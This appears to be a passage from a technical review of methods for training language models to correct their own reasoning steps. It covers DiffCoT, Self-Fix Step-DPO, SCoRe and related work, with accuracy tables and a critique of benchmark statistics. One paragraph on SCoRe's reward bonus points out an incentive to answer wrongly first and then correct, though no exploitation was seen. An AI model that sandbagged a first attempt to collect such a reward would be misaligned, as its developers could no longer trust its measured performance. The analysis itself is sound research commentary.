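| Chosen window | 26 − 4 = 22 pink | 22 − 6 = 16 pink and 15 − 12 = 3 green | 24 yellow, unchanged (1.0) |
| Rejected window | 26 − 4 = 22 pink | 15 − 6 = 9 green | 24 yellow, still in the truck (0.75) |

Both windows begin with the same first step, so it cancels out of the loss. Step 2 provides the useful signal by teaching the model to write the true count of the green hats after reading a false one. Step 3 adds mostly noise, because it teaches the model to prefer one true statement to another.

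A possible weakness of this pair is that the loss gives no direct reward for keeping a correct step. The newest step in the prefix is always the lowest-ranked one, so the chosen window always replaces it. The only step the model should leave alone is the clean one at the start of the window, which cancels out of the loss. The model could therefore learn to rewrite recent steps whether or not they need it. Final accuracy combines the mistakes that rewriting repairs with any it introduces, so counting each separately would be more informative.

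Another limitation is that the search samples every candidate after the best earlier steps. When a flawed prefix contains two weak steps, the second was therefore written without the first in view. In a real solution, the second mistake often builds on the first. For example, a model that leaves 9 green hats at step 2 would carry the 9 into its total. The search never produces this continuation because it never follows the lower-ranked candidates.

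Cao and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with collecting all the data before training starts. The flawed steps come from the original backbone, and the trained model may make different ones. Training on these steps therefore reduces exposure bias but doesn't remove it. Collecting fresh prefixes during training, as DAgger does, would help.

Their example of a revision concerns Carla, who is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The model's first four steps were:

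1. 40% of the file is 80 GB.
2. The first 80 GB takes 40 minutes.
3. The restart takes 20 minutes.
4. After the restart, 200 − 80 = 120 GB remain.

The last step is wrong because Carla has to download the whole file again. In the next round, the model rewrote steps 3 and 4 and added step 5. In step 3, it now calculated the time so far as 40 + 20 = 60 minutes, and in step 4 it calculated 100 minutes for the full 200 GB. In step 5, it proposed adding the time before and after the interruption, which gives the correct answer of 160 minutes.

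The revision corrected a misreading of the problem, not just an arithmetic slip. An ordinary model could also recover here by writing "but she has to start again" as its fifth step, but DiffCoT removes the false statement from the solution, so later steps can't build on it. A mistake in step 1 or 2 would already have been outside the window.

Rewriting earlier steps also means producing more text. If the model rewrites up to two earlier steps each time it adds a new one, a five-step solution requires it to write 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 steps, compared with five for Step-DPO. Cao and colleagues warn that changing earlier steps makes generation less certain and harder to control, and usually requires more training and more data.

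### Accuracy on four backbones

Cao and colleagues compared DiffCoT with other methods on GSM8K, SVAMP and the five difficulty levels of MATH, using 300 test problems from each. They prompted the models to write a fixed number of steps, between three and five depending on the set. The scores are percentages, averaged over three runs, and "CPO" stands for Chain of Preference Optimization:

| Backbone | Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
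|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Untrained | 62.5 | 72.2 | 43.3 | 29.0 | 13.0 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| | CPO | 61.6 | 73.3 | 39.0 | 28.7 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| | Step-DPO | 63.0 | 75.7 | 43.5 | 28.9 | 15.7 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| | Full-Step-DPO | 63.2 | 76.2 | 39.6 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| | DiffCoT | 64.4 | 76.9 | 39.3 | 26.6 | 17.2 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 84.7 | 86.8 | 59.3 | 35.0 | 21.6 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
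| | CPO | 85.7 | 87.2 | 60.1 | 35.8 | 21.5 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| | Step-DPO | 87.5 | 88.3 | 61.9 | 34.1 | 24.5 | 12.3 | 5.0 |
| | Full-Step-DPO | 87.2 | 89.7 | 64.5 | 39.9 | 27.6 | 18.4 | 5.1 |
| | DiffCoT | 88.5 | 90.2 | 75.0 | 48.7 | 33.1 | 24.4 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 87.3 | 86.4 | 69.7 | 51.1 | 31.3 | 14.0 | 4.9 |
| | CPO | 88.0 | 86.4 | 70.4 | 52.0 | 31.6 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| | Step-DPO | 86.4 | 87.7 | 71.2 | 51.9 | 32.3 | 14.8 | 5.5 |
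| | Full-Step-DPO | 88.7 | 87.9 | 74.3 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| | DiffCoT | 91.5 | 89.3 | 77.0 | 58.1 | 42.8 | 26.6 | 14.9 |
| Ministral3-8B | Untrained | 61.5 | 82.6 | 50.8 | 30.2 | 22.9 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| | CPO | 63.8 | 82.5 | 50.3 | 29.8 | 22.5 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| | Step-DPO | 66.3 | 79.1 | 57.2 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 | 5.3 |
| | Full-Step-DPO | 65.9 | 79.9 | 57.5 | 37.2 | 28.1 | 13.7 | 5.4 |
| | DiffCoT | 67.4 | 83.9 | 63.0 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 11.5 | 7.0 |

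DiffCoT has the highest score in 25 of the 28 comparisons. The exceptions are Levels 1 and 2 with Llama3-8B and Level 4 with Ministral3-8B. Cao and colleagues give Level 1 with Llama3-8B as an example and call Step-DPO's score slightly higher, but Step-DPO beats DiffCoT by 4.2 points there, and the untrained model beats it by 4.0. On Level 2 with Llama3-8B, DiffCoT scores below the untrained model and every other method.

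DiffCoT's advantage depends on the backbone. Averaged over the seven sets, it beats the strongest competing method by 5.8 points on Qwen3-4B, 5.0 on Qwen3-8B and 2.4 on Ministral3-8B, but by only 0.1 on Llama3-8B. Cao and colleagues suggest that stronger models make better use of DiffCoT's more complex training data. With four backbones from three families, it's hard to tell whether the larger gains come from model strength or from something particular to Qwen.

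The advantage also depends on the problems. On GSM8K and SVAMP, DiffCoT leads the best of the three rivals by 0.5 to 2.8 points, or one to nine problems out of 300. On MATH with the two Qwen models, it leads by 2.7 to 10.5 points. Cao and colleagues attribute the larger gains on hard problems to the variety of solution paths in the training data, which matters more when few paths lead to the right answer. Part of the gap may instead come from the scoring, since a correct number in the wrong format counts as wrong and looser rules raise many of the MATH scores sharply. DiffCoT also leads in most of their results on full test sets and on AIME, a harder competition.

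Some features of the comparison favour DiffCoT. It generates more text per answer than the step-level methods, and the table doesn't adjust for that. One of the five candidates for each training step comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, so some of the gain could come from learning a stronger model's steps. However, steps written by GPT-4 gave Step-DPO no advantage.

The Full-Step-DPO rows also come from a modified version of the method. Cao and colleagues kept its weighted loss but used success rates from rollouts as the step scores instead of training its process reward model. This has the advantage of giving both methods the same kind of label. But a reward model can smooth out random noise in individual labels, so the original method might have scored higher.

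### Which parts of the method matter

Cao and colleagues changed one part of DiffCoT at a time on two backbones. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K and then on SVAMP:

| Version | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.4 / 76.9 | 88.5 / 90.2 |
| Window of one step | 62.9 / 75.8 | 87.3 / 88.2 |
| Window of all steps | 55.4 / 68.5 | 80.0 / 82.5 |
| Shuffled noise | 62.6 / 75.5 | 86.7 / 87.7 |

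With a window of one step, the model writes one step at a time, much as in ordinary reasoning, though it still trains on differently constructed prefixes. Its accuracy falls by 1.1 to 2.0 points, to about the level of Step-DPO, so most of DiffCoT's small lead on these two sets seems to come from rewriting several steps together.

Accuracy is much worse when the window covers the whole solution, at 3.7 to 7.1 points below that of the untrained model. Cao and colleagues explain that a longer window lets the model correct more of the solution but weakens the step-by-step order of the reasoning, and that repeated rewriting makes the text unstable.

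Shuffling the noise removes the link between a candidate's rank and its place in the schedule. All four scores fall by 1.4 to 2.5 points, to slightly below those for a window of one step. So the longer window seems to help only when the training data move in an orderly way from weak steps to good ones. The test doesn't show that later steps in particular need more noise, because shuffling also breaks the quality ranking. Giving every step in the window the same noise level would test that claim separately.

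All these tests use the two datasets on which DiffCoT gained least. The differences of one or two points amount to three to six problems out of 300, though they have the same sign on both backbones. Nobody has tested whether the window or the noise schedule explains the much larger gains on MATH.

The value of β matters less. Cao and colleagues tried four values from 0.05 to 0.2 on SVAMP and Level 4 of MATH, and 0.1 was best every time. The other values lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.0 points. The scores at 0.1 match those in the main table, so if the researchers chose β from this test, the main results on those sets are slightly too high.

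### Recovery from a corrupted prefix

Cao and colleagues also tested recovery directly, on 300 GSM8K problems with several backbones. They stopped each solution at about the midpoint and replaced each earlier step, with probability ω, with a low-reward alternative from model-generated solutions. The model then had to continue to a final answer. They compared DiffCoT with only one baseline, Full-Step-DPO. They plot correction success rates against ω and report that DiffCoT's were substantially higher in every setting.

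The result is evidence that DiffCoT works as intended, but the test closely resembles its training. DiffCoT learns from prefixes in which low-ranked candidates replace good steps, and the test builds its prefixes in the same way. As in the training data, the inserted steps are independent of one another, so the test doesn't include a mistake that later steps have built on. Full-Step-DPO compares complete solutions and isn't trained to improve a flawed prefix.

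The test also covers only one kind of error, a plausible step that tends to lead to a wrong answer. It doesn't include a changed digit, a misquoted number from the problem or a false claim from another author. Some of the inserted steps may not be errors. In the hard-hat problem, the bare equation 26 − 4 = 22 had a success rate of zero. It would therefore qualify as a low-reward alternative, even though a model could continue from it correctly without fixing anything.

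Position also helps, because GSM8K solutions have at most five steps in this setup. Only two or three steps come before the midpoint, so even a short window can cover most of them. In a twenty-step solution, many of the earlier mistakes would fall outside it.

The rate can mix recovery with ordinary accuracy. If two steps come before the midpoint and ω is 0.3, 49% of the prefixes contain no replacement. Unless the rate excludes these prefixes, a model that is better at GSM8K will score higher on them. The robustness ratio, which adjusts for each model's accuracy after a clean prefix, would separate the two effects.

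Full-Step-DPO is also a limited baseline for DiffCoT, because the two methods differ in their prefixes and loss as well as in whether they can rewrite earlier steps. DiffCoT with a window of one step would be a closer comparison. If that version recovered from errors nearly as often as the full method, training on flawed prefixes would be enough for recovery, and the model wouldn't need to rewrite its earlier steps.

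## Can a model be trained to notice and fix its own wrong step?

A model can also recover from a mistake by leaving the wrong step in place, flagging it as wrong, and writing a corrected version next. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* introduced a method for training this behaviour, Self-Fix Step-DPO, in August 2026. The first of its two stages is ordinary Step-DPO. The second uses prefixes that end with a wrong step and trains the model to prefer flagging and correcting that step to continuing from it.

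Suppose the correct steps $s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}$ are followed by a wrong step $s_k^-$. The stage-two loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(c_k^+) - \Delta(s_{k+1}^-)]\big)$$

Here $c_k^+$ is a flag followed by the corrected step, and $s_{k+1}^-$ is the step that came after the mistake in the original wrong solution. Both log-probability changes, Δ, are conditioned on a prefix that includes the mistake, so the loss doesn't train the model to write the mistake.

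For the button problem, a pair might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prefix | Shane gave Mark 14 × 3 = 42 buttons. Mark then had 42 + 14 = 54. |
| Chosen | The previous step is incorrect. Mark then had 42 + 14 = 56. |
| Rejected | Sam took 54 ÷ 2 = 27. |

The rejected text matches GPT-4o-mini's continuation in Aravindan and Kejriwal's test.

The researchers made 8,416 of these pairs from the roughly 10,000 pairs that Lai and colleagues had collected for Step-DPO. They moved each rejected step into the prefix, used the next step of the wrong solution as the new rejected text, and put a phrase such as "Wait" before the correct step. They describe this version as teacher-free, although Lai and colleagues had relied on GPT-4 or human readers to locate the errors. In a second version, GPT-4o explains why the step is wrong, and the explanation goes between that phrase and the correct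 step.

The data have two limitations. All seven backbones train on the same pairs, so most of them learn to correct another model's mistakes. Every stage-two prefix also ends with a mistake, so this stage has no examples in which the model should continue without making a correction.

### What the second stage adds

Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Self-Fix Step-DPO raised accuracy from its level before this training by an average of 1.11 points on MATH and 0.69 on GSM8K, or 1.36 and 0.87 with explanations. Most of the MATH gain came from stage one, since Step-DPO alone added 0.90 points on MATH and 0.31 on GSM8K. Stage two added the remaining 0.2 points or so on MATH and 0.4 on GSM8K, or about 0.5 and 0.6 with explanations.

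The table shows the difference from Step-DPO in percentage points. Bold marks the improvements that pass the paper's significance test:

| Backbone | MATH | MATH, with explanations | GSM8K | GSM8K, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B-SFT | **+0.4** | **+0.4** | **+0.9** | **+1.3** |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | **+0.3** | +0.1 | +0.3 | **+0.4** |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | **+1.5** | **+2.0** | **+0.4** | −0.2 |
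| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | +0.1 | **+0.4** | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.1 | **+0.3** | +0.3 | **+1.1** |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 | **+0.7** |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | −0.1 | +0.1 | **+0.4** | **+0.4** |

Six of the 14 differences without explanations pass a one-sided McNemar's test, as do nine of the 14 with them. The test considers only the problems that one model solves and the other doesn't, and checks whether chance could explain the split. Some of the passing results are surprising. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's 0.4-point gain on GSM8K is five problems out of 1,319. For that gain to pass, stage two must have fixed five problems and broken none, despite four more epochs of training, because a split of six to one fails (p = 0.06). The test also takes each trained model as given, so it can't show whether a second training run would produce the same difference.

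The extra training might itself explain the gains. The researchers don't describe a control run in which a Step-DPO model gets four more passes on ordinary step pairs.

Stage two helped more on problems unlike the training data. Without explanations, it raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points on 385 questions from the 2023 Chinese university entrance exam and 2.5 points on 272 undergraduate science and mathematics problems. But two backbones, DeepSeekMath-7B-SFT and Qwen2-7B-SFT, account for three quarters of the 2.5-point gain. The researchers ran no significance tests on these two question sets because of their small size.

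Without stage one, correction training made both models worse on MATH. Qwen2-7B-SFT scored 53.9% before either stage, 53.1% after correction training alone, and 55.6% after both stages. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 55.7%, 53.1% and 58.6% under the same three conditions. (The paper reports the drop from 58.6% as 4.1 points instead of 5.5, but either figure puts the model below its score before either stage.)

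The researchers' explanation is that a model with weak step-level reasoning gets noisy signals when it learns to judge and repair steps at the same time. The lack of correct prefixes in stage two may also matter, since the model could learn to flag steps whether or not they are wrong. Training on both kinds of pair together would supply those prefixes, and it helped Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which reached 56.9% on MATH, but Qwen2-7B-SFT reached only 53.3%.

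### When a second look does harm

A model that checks its work can also change a correct answer to a wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. After two rounds, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4 and from 62.0% to 36.5% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the problems, but it more often made a correct answer wrong than corrected a wrong one.

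The models could fix some of their mistakes but lacked a reliable way to tell which answers needed fixing. When Huang and colleagues used the known answers to stop the correction process as soon as the model was right, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

The cost of false alarms grows with accuracy. Suppose a share $a$ of first answers is right, and that checking fixes a share $f$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

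$$(1-a)f - ah$$

which is positive only if $f/h > a/(1-a)$. At 50% accuracy, the model just has to fix a larger share than it spoils. At 86%, roughly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, $f$ has to be more than six times $h$. If the model fixed 30% of its wrong answers and spoiled 6% of its right ones, it would lose about one point.

Newer models often improve their answers when prompted to review them. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models, with no extra training. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the model can check a proposed answer against a list of conditions. Mistral Large's accuracy on these rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning benchmark, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected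 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, more than a third of those it had right. Because the study didn't use GSM8K, its results can't show how much of the change since 2023 is due to better models and how much to tasks that suit checking.

Reasoning models check their answers without being asked, but this seldom changes the result. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined the text that eight reasoning models wrote after reaching a first answer to mathematics problems. More than 90% of the rechecks did not change the answer, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. The extra text raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

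### Imitating corrections and practising them

The most direct way to teach correction is SFT on examples in which a right attempt follows a wrong one. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash before developing their own method, SCoRe. In their tests, the model solves a problem, is told that there might be an error, and writes a second solution. Their training examples were either the model's own successful corrections or artificial ones that paired a wrong solution with a right one. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

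The results are for 500 MATH problems. The last two columns give percentages of all problems, not of the wrong or right answers:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| SFT on own corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| SFT on artificial pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
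| The same, plus right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons why imitation fails. One is distribution shift, which is related to exposure bias. The examples contain mistakes by the original model, but the trained model makes different ones. As training on artificial pairs continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts and worse at correcting its own. In programming, a model trained on artificial pairs repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, almost as many as a model trained with SCoRe (60.6%). But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second, while the SCoRe model's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

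The other reason is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then barely change it. Training on the artificial pairs with right-to-right examples shows this most clearly, because no answer in that row changed between right and wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts also collapsed. On the training problems, repeating a good first answer gets as much reward as making a real correction.

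SCoRe uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the model practises on its own current mistakes. To prevent collapse, its first stage rewards only the second attempt, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

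$$r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)$$

With α = 2, an illustrative value, a right second answer earns 3 if the first was wrong and 1 if the first was right. Changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −2. This creates an incentive to get the first attempt wrong, since a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total and two right answers earn only 2. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this, because first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

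SCoRe turned an 11.2-point loss in accuracy on the second attempt into a 4.4-point gain. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The gain was 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a single attempt reached 61.8%. SCoRe's final accuracy was 2.6 points higher, a difference of 13 problems, but it generated about twice as much text.

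SCoRe's official code is not public, as *PAG* (2025) notes, so other researchers have had to test their own versions of it. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) applied SCoRe to Qwen3 models and found that the second solution often hit the length limit on easier problems, which lowered average accuracy. Self-Fix Step-DPO avoids this problem by rewriting one step instead of the whole solution.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, combine imitation with practice. Their models alternate between attempting a problem and verifying the attempt, and try again whenever the verification finds an error. Training starts with SFT on 3,100 to 4,600 examples with up to four attempts each. The wrong attempts come from the model itself, and the loss skips them, so the model learns to write only the verifications and the final correct solution. Reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems follows.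 The reward depends either on the final answer or on every attempt and verification. Accuracy on MATH-500 was:

| Backbone | Untrained | After SFT | Final answer rewarded | Every attempt and check rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0 | 49.6 | 55.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.2 | 61.2 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 81.6 | 84.4 | 83.4 |

Little of the 30.6-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is due to self-correction in particular, since SFT on the same number of long solutions from a stronger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, reached 80.2%. On Llama, however, most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues report that reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-Math-7B fix more wrong answers and spoil fewer right ones, as SCoRe did.

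LEMMA (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises accuracy through imitation alone. Each of its 88,900 examples contains a solution cut off at the first wrong step, a sentence acknowledging the error, and either a correct continuation or a fresh start. LLaMA3-8B, the model being trained, made some of the errors, while GPT-4o planted others and wrote the corrections. After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, LLaMA3-8B scored 38.3% on MATH and 79.2% on GSM8K, compared with 31.8% and 72.1% after training on a similar number of ordinary GPT-4o solutions.

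Cutting the solution at the first error was essential, since MATH accuracy fell to 22.8% without it. Using only the model's own errors also lowered accuracy, to 32.1% with the same amount of data, which Pan and colleagues attribute to less variety. They measured final accuracy, which can rise without better correction, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for training on a model's own mistakes. When Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions with six candidate answers instead of one, accuracy rose by 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later revisions.

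*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives more direct evidence that imitation can teach correction. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own text. Across 14 models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own text. SFT on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced this gap by 76%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%. But the models could often recognise these errors. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Imitation may therefore bring out an existing ability to correct without helping with errors the model can't recognise.

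Self-Fix Step-DPO is probably also vulnerable to distribution shift, because its wrong steps come from a fixed dataset. Unlike SFT, it uses rejected texts, but these show only how not to continue after a mistake.

### Correcting more often but scoring lower

The Self-Fix researchers compared their method with LEMMA and S²R on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | Self-correction rate | Error recall |
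|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 86.2 | 37.0 | Not reported |
| LEMMA | 48.5 | 83.3 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| S²R | 48.7 | 84.4 | 46.5 | 54.6 |
| Self-Fix Step-DPO | 51.0 | 86.7 | 28.8 | 33.2 |
| Self-Fix Step-DPO with explanations | 51.7 | 87.1 | 23.9 | 35.9 |

Error recall is the share of wrong steps that the model flags. LEMMA and S²R have higher error recall and self-correction rates, but lower accuracy than even the untrained model. The researchers conclude that these models correct too much, following a learned template instead of identifying real errors.

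One of their examples shows how this can happen. Each of 11 football players must pass the ball to every other player three times, so the drill takes 11 × 10 × 3 = 330 passes. The LEMMA model first counted each pair of players once and got 165. Its check gave the correct 330, but then it wrote "Wait a second", treated the two results as inconsistent, and went back to 165. The S²R model also got 165, and its verification repeated the mistake and marked the answer correct.

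The self-correction rates are hard to interpret because the paper defines them one way and discusses them another. It defines the rate as the share of solutions containing a self-correction that are correct, which measures accuracy, but discusses it as how often the model corrects itself. If the numbers are frequencies, Self-Fix Step-DPO corrects itself less often than S²R, as the researchers argue. If they follow the definition, its corrected solutions are right only 28.8% of the time, against 46.5% for S²R. That could mean that its corrections are worse, or that it attempts them only on harder problems.

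Error recall doesn't count false alarms, so a model that flagged every step would score 100% while damaging many correct solutions. Finding errors and fixing them are also partly separate skills. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors when asked to look for them but corrected 29.1% when asked to try again. The correction rate fell to 12.8% when the model was given its own guess about where the error was.

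The low accuracy of the two competing methods may have another cause. The researchers describe both as SFT baselines, and the S²R scores they report are close to those Ma and colleagues got before reinforcement learning, not after it. SFT can also harm this backbone when the training data contains no corrections. When Ma and colleagues trained it on the datasets' ordinary solutions, its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 48.0% to 31.0%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Self-Fix Step-DPO is better than the full S²R method, or that too much correction caused the low accuracy.

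The researchers detect corrections by searching for the phrases they used in training, including "Wait" and "Let's pause and consider what we know so far". These phrases can appear where nothing is wrong, and a model can also correct a number implicitly, without announcing it. Silver and colleagues saw both implicit and explicit corrections in their tests with planted errors.

A correct final answer doesn't show that the model found its mistake. On one trigonometry question, a model trained with explanations judged all four statements true, although one had to be false. It then labelled a correct identity as the error, replaced it with the same identity, and chose the right option.

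An impossible result prompted the correction in that example and in several others in the paper. One model recalculated after finding that 38.4 people had attended a concert, and another after finding that a cleaner spent 250% of the working day on classrooms. In the button problem, neither result looks impossible, because 27 buttons is as plausible an answer as 28.

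## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

Most of the gains described so far are differences of a few points on the same few sets of mathematics problems. How much such a difference means depends on the number of problems, the rule for marking answers, the prompt, and whether the problems were in the model's pretraining data.

### The test sets

A program scores each test set by comparing the model's final answers with the known correct answers, without checking the reasoning steps. The last column gives the standard error, in percentage points, at a score typical of models in this field.

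| Test set | Test problems | Content | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Grade-school word problems | 0.9 (at 87%) |
| SVAMP | 206 | Short arithmetic word problems | 2.1 (at 90%) |
| MATH | 5,000 | Competition problems in five levels of difficulty | 0.7 (at 55%) |
| GaoKao2023 | 385 | The 2023 Chinese university entrance exam | 2.5 (at 45%) |
| OCWCourses | 272 | Undergraduate science and mathematics | 2.4 (at 20%) |
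| AIME 2025 | 30 | A US competition for strong high-school students | 8.4 (at 30%) |

GSM8K problems need two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, as *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes. MATH problems usually need longer derivations, and their number rises with difficulty, from 437 at Level 1 to 1,324 at Level 5. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) lists the seven subjects in MATH, from prealgebra to precalculus, and describes the usual marking, in which a program normalises the answer so that differences in notation don't count, then checks for an exact match. AIME is simpler to mark because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which also makes lucky guesses rare. The median entrant solves four to six of the 15 questions on an exam, and AIME 2025 combines two exams.

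MATH and AIME no longer separate the strongest models. Vals AI, an independent tester, stopped running *MATH 500* on new models after scores converged near the top, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro leading at 96.4% in January 2026. It stopped running *AIME* on new models in April for the same reason, with a top score of 98.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic don't report MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). To rank strong models, researchers now add harder sets such as AIME 2026, APEX and HLE-Gold, all of which are used in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026).

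Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and the differences between them are within the noise. They found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated. But saturation depends on which models are compared, and most work on preference optimisation uses much weaker models than these. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that six open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved no problems on AIME 2024 or 2025, although several models in the comparison did well on GSM8K.

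MATH still leaves plenty of room for improvement for backbones of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The seven models in the Self-Fix Step-DPO experiments scored between 50.4% and 83.6% on it before training. On GSM8K they already scored between 85.0% and 95.2%, so the best of them had answered only about 63 problems incorrectly.

Problems that every model solves can still help compare models, because the solutions differ. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, a language model compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how well the models that wrote the solutions would do on harder problems. The predictions had about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. In mathematics, however, the method did not beat that baseline in early 2024, early 2025 or early 2026, so it can't yet replace a harder test.

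### How large a gain has to be

A test set is a sample of the problems a model might face, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If the model's true accuracy is $s$ and the set has $n$ problems, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A score of 64% on 300 problems has a standard error of 2.8 points. If two models with similar scores are tested on separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference between them is 3.9 points, so the gap must be almost 8 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. On GSM8K with Llama3-8B, DiffCoT beat the untrained model by 1.9 points and Full-Step-DPO by 1.2.

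This calculation is too pessimistic when both models answer the same problems. On most problems, both models succeed or both fail, so those problems don't show which model is better. McNemar's test, which the Self-Fix researchers used, leaves them out and counts only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't. If the models are equally good, each of these problems is equally likely to have been solved by either model.

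Suppose a trained model solves nine more problems out of 300 than its backbone, a gain of three percentage points. If it solved 12 problems that the backbone missed and missed 3 that the backbone solved, the probability of a split at least this favourable by chance is 0.02. If those counts were 40 and 31, the probability is about 0.17. The formula for separate samples uses only the overall scores and the number of problems, so it gives about 0.22 in both cases if the scores are 61% and 64%.

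McNemar's test requires a record of which problems each model solved, so readers can't apply it to a table of percentages. Cao and colleagues instead report p < 0.05 from a t-test on averages over three runs. If all three runs used the same problems, the t-test indicates only whether a gain would survive retraining. McNemar's test indicates only whether the gain would carry over to other problems, so a convincing result needs both tests.

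The Self-Fix researchers didn't run significance tests on GaoKao2023 and OCWCourses because the sets were small. On small sets, the exact version of McNemar's test they used misses more real gains but doesn't give more false positives. Their second-largest gain over Step-DPO on OCWCourses without explanations, after one of 8.1 points, was 5.2 points for DeepSeekMath-7B-SFT, or 14 problems out of 272. That gain would be statistically significant if no more than about 60 problems were solved by only one of the two models.

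It isn't clear how many problems DiffCoT's main results are based on. Cao and colleagues write that they randomly sampled at most 300 test problems from each dataset, but their table of test-set sizes lists the full sets, including all 1,319 problems of GSM8K. The scores don't show which number was used. An average over three runs of 300 problems is a multiple of one-ninth of a percentage point, so it can't end in .5 if rounded to one decimal place, or in .9 if truncated to one. The GSM8K scores include both 62.5 and 65.9, so either some of them are based on a different number of problems or runs, or the researchers didn't round them all the same way.

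The untrained Qwen3-4B scores 86.8% on SVAMP in the main results but 80.5% in a separate table for the full test set. The main results should already cover the full set, since its 206 problems are fewer than the limit. Random sampling can't explain the difference, because the model always picks its most probable next token in these tests.

The full-set results for Level 4 of MATH, which has 1,214 problems, are more informative:

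| Backbone | Test problems | Untrained | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO | DiffCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Main results | 7.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 9.5 |
| | Full set | 6.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Main results | 10.5 | 12.3 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| | Full set | 8.2 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 22.6 |
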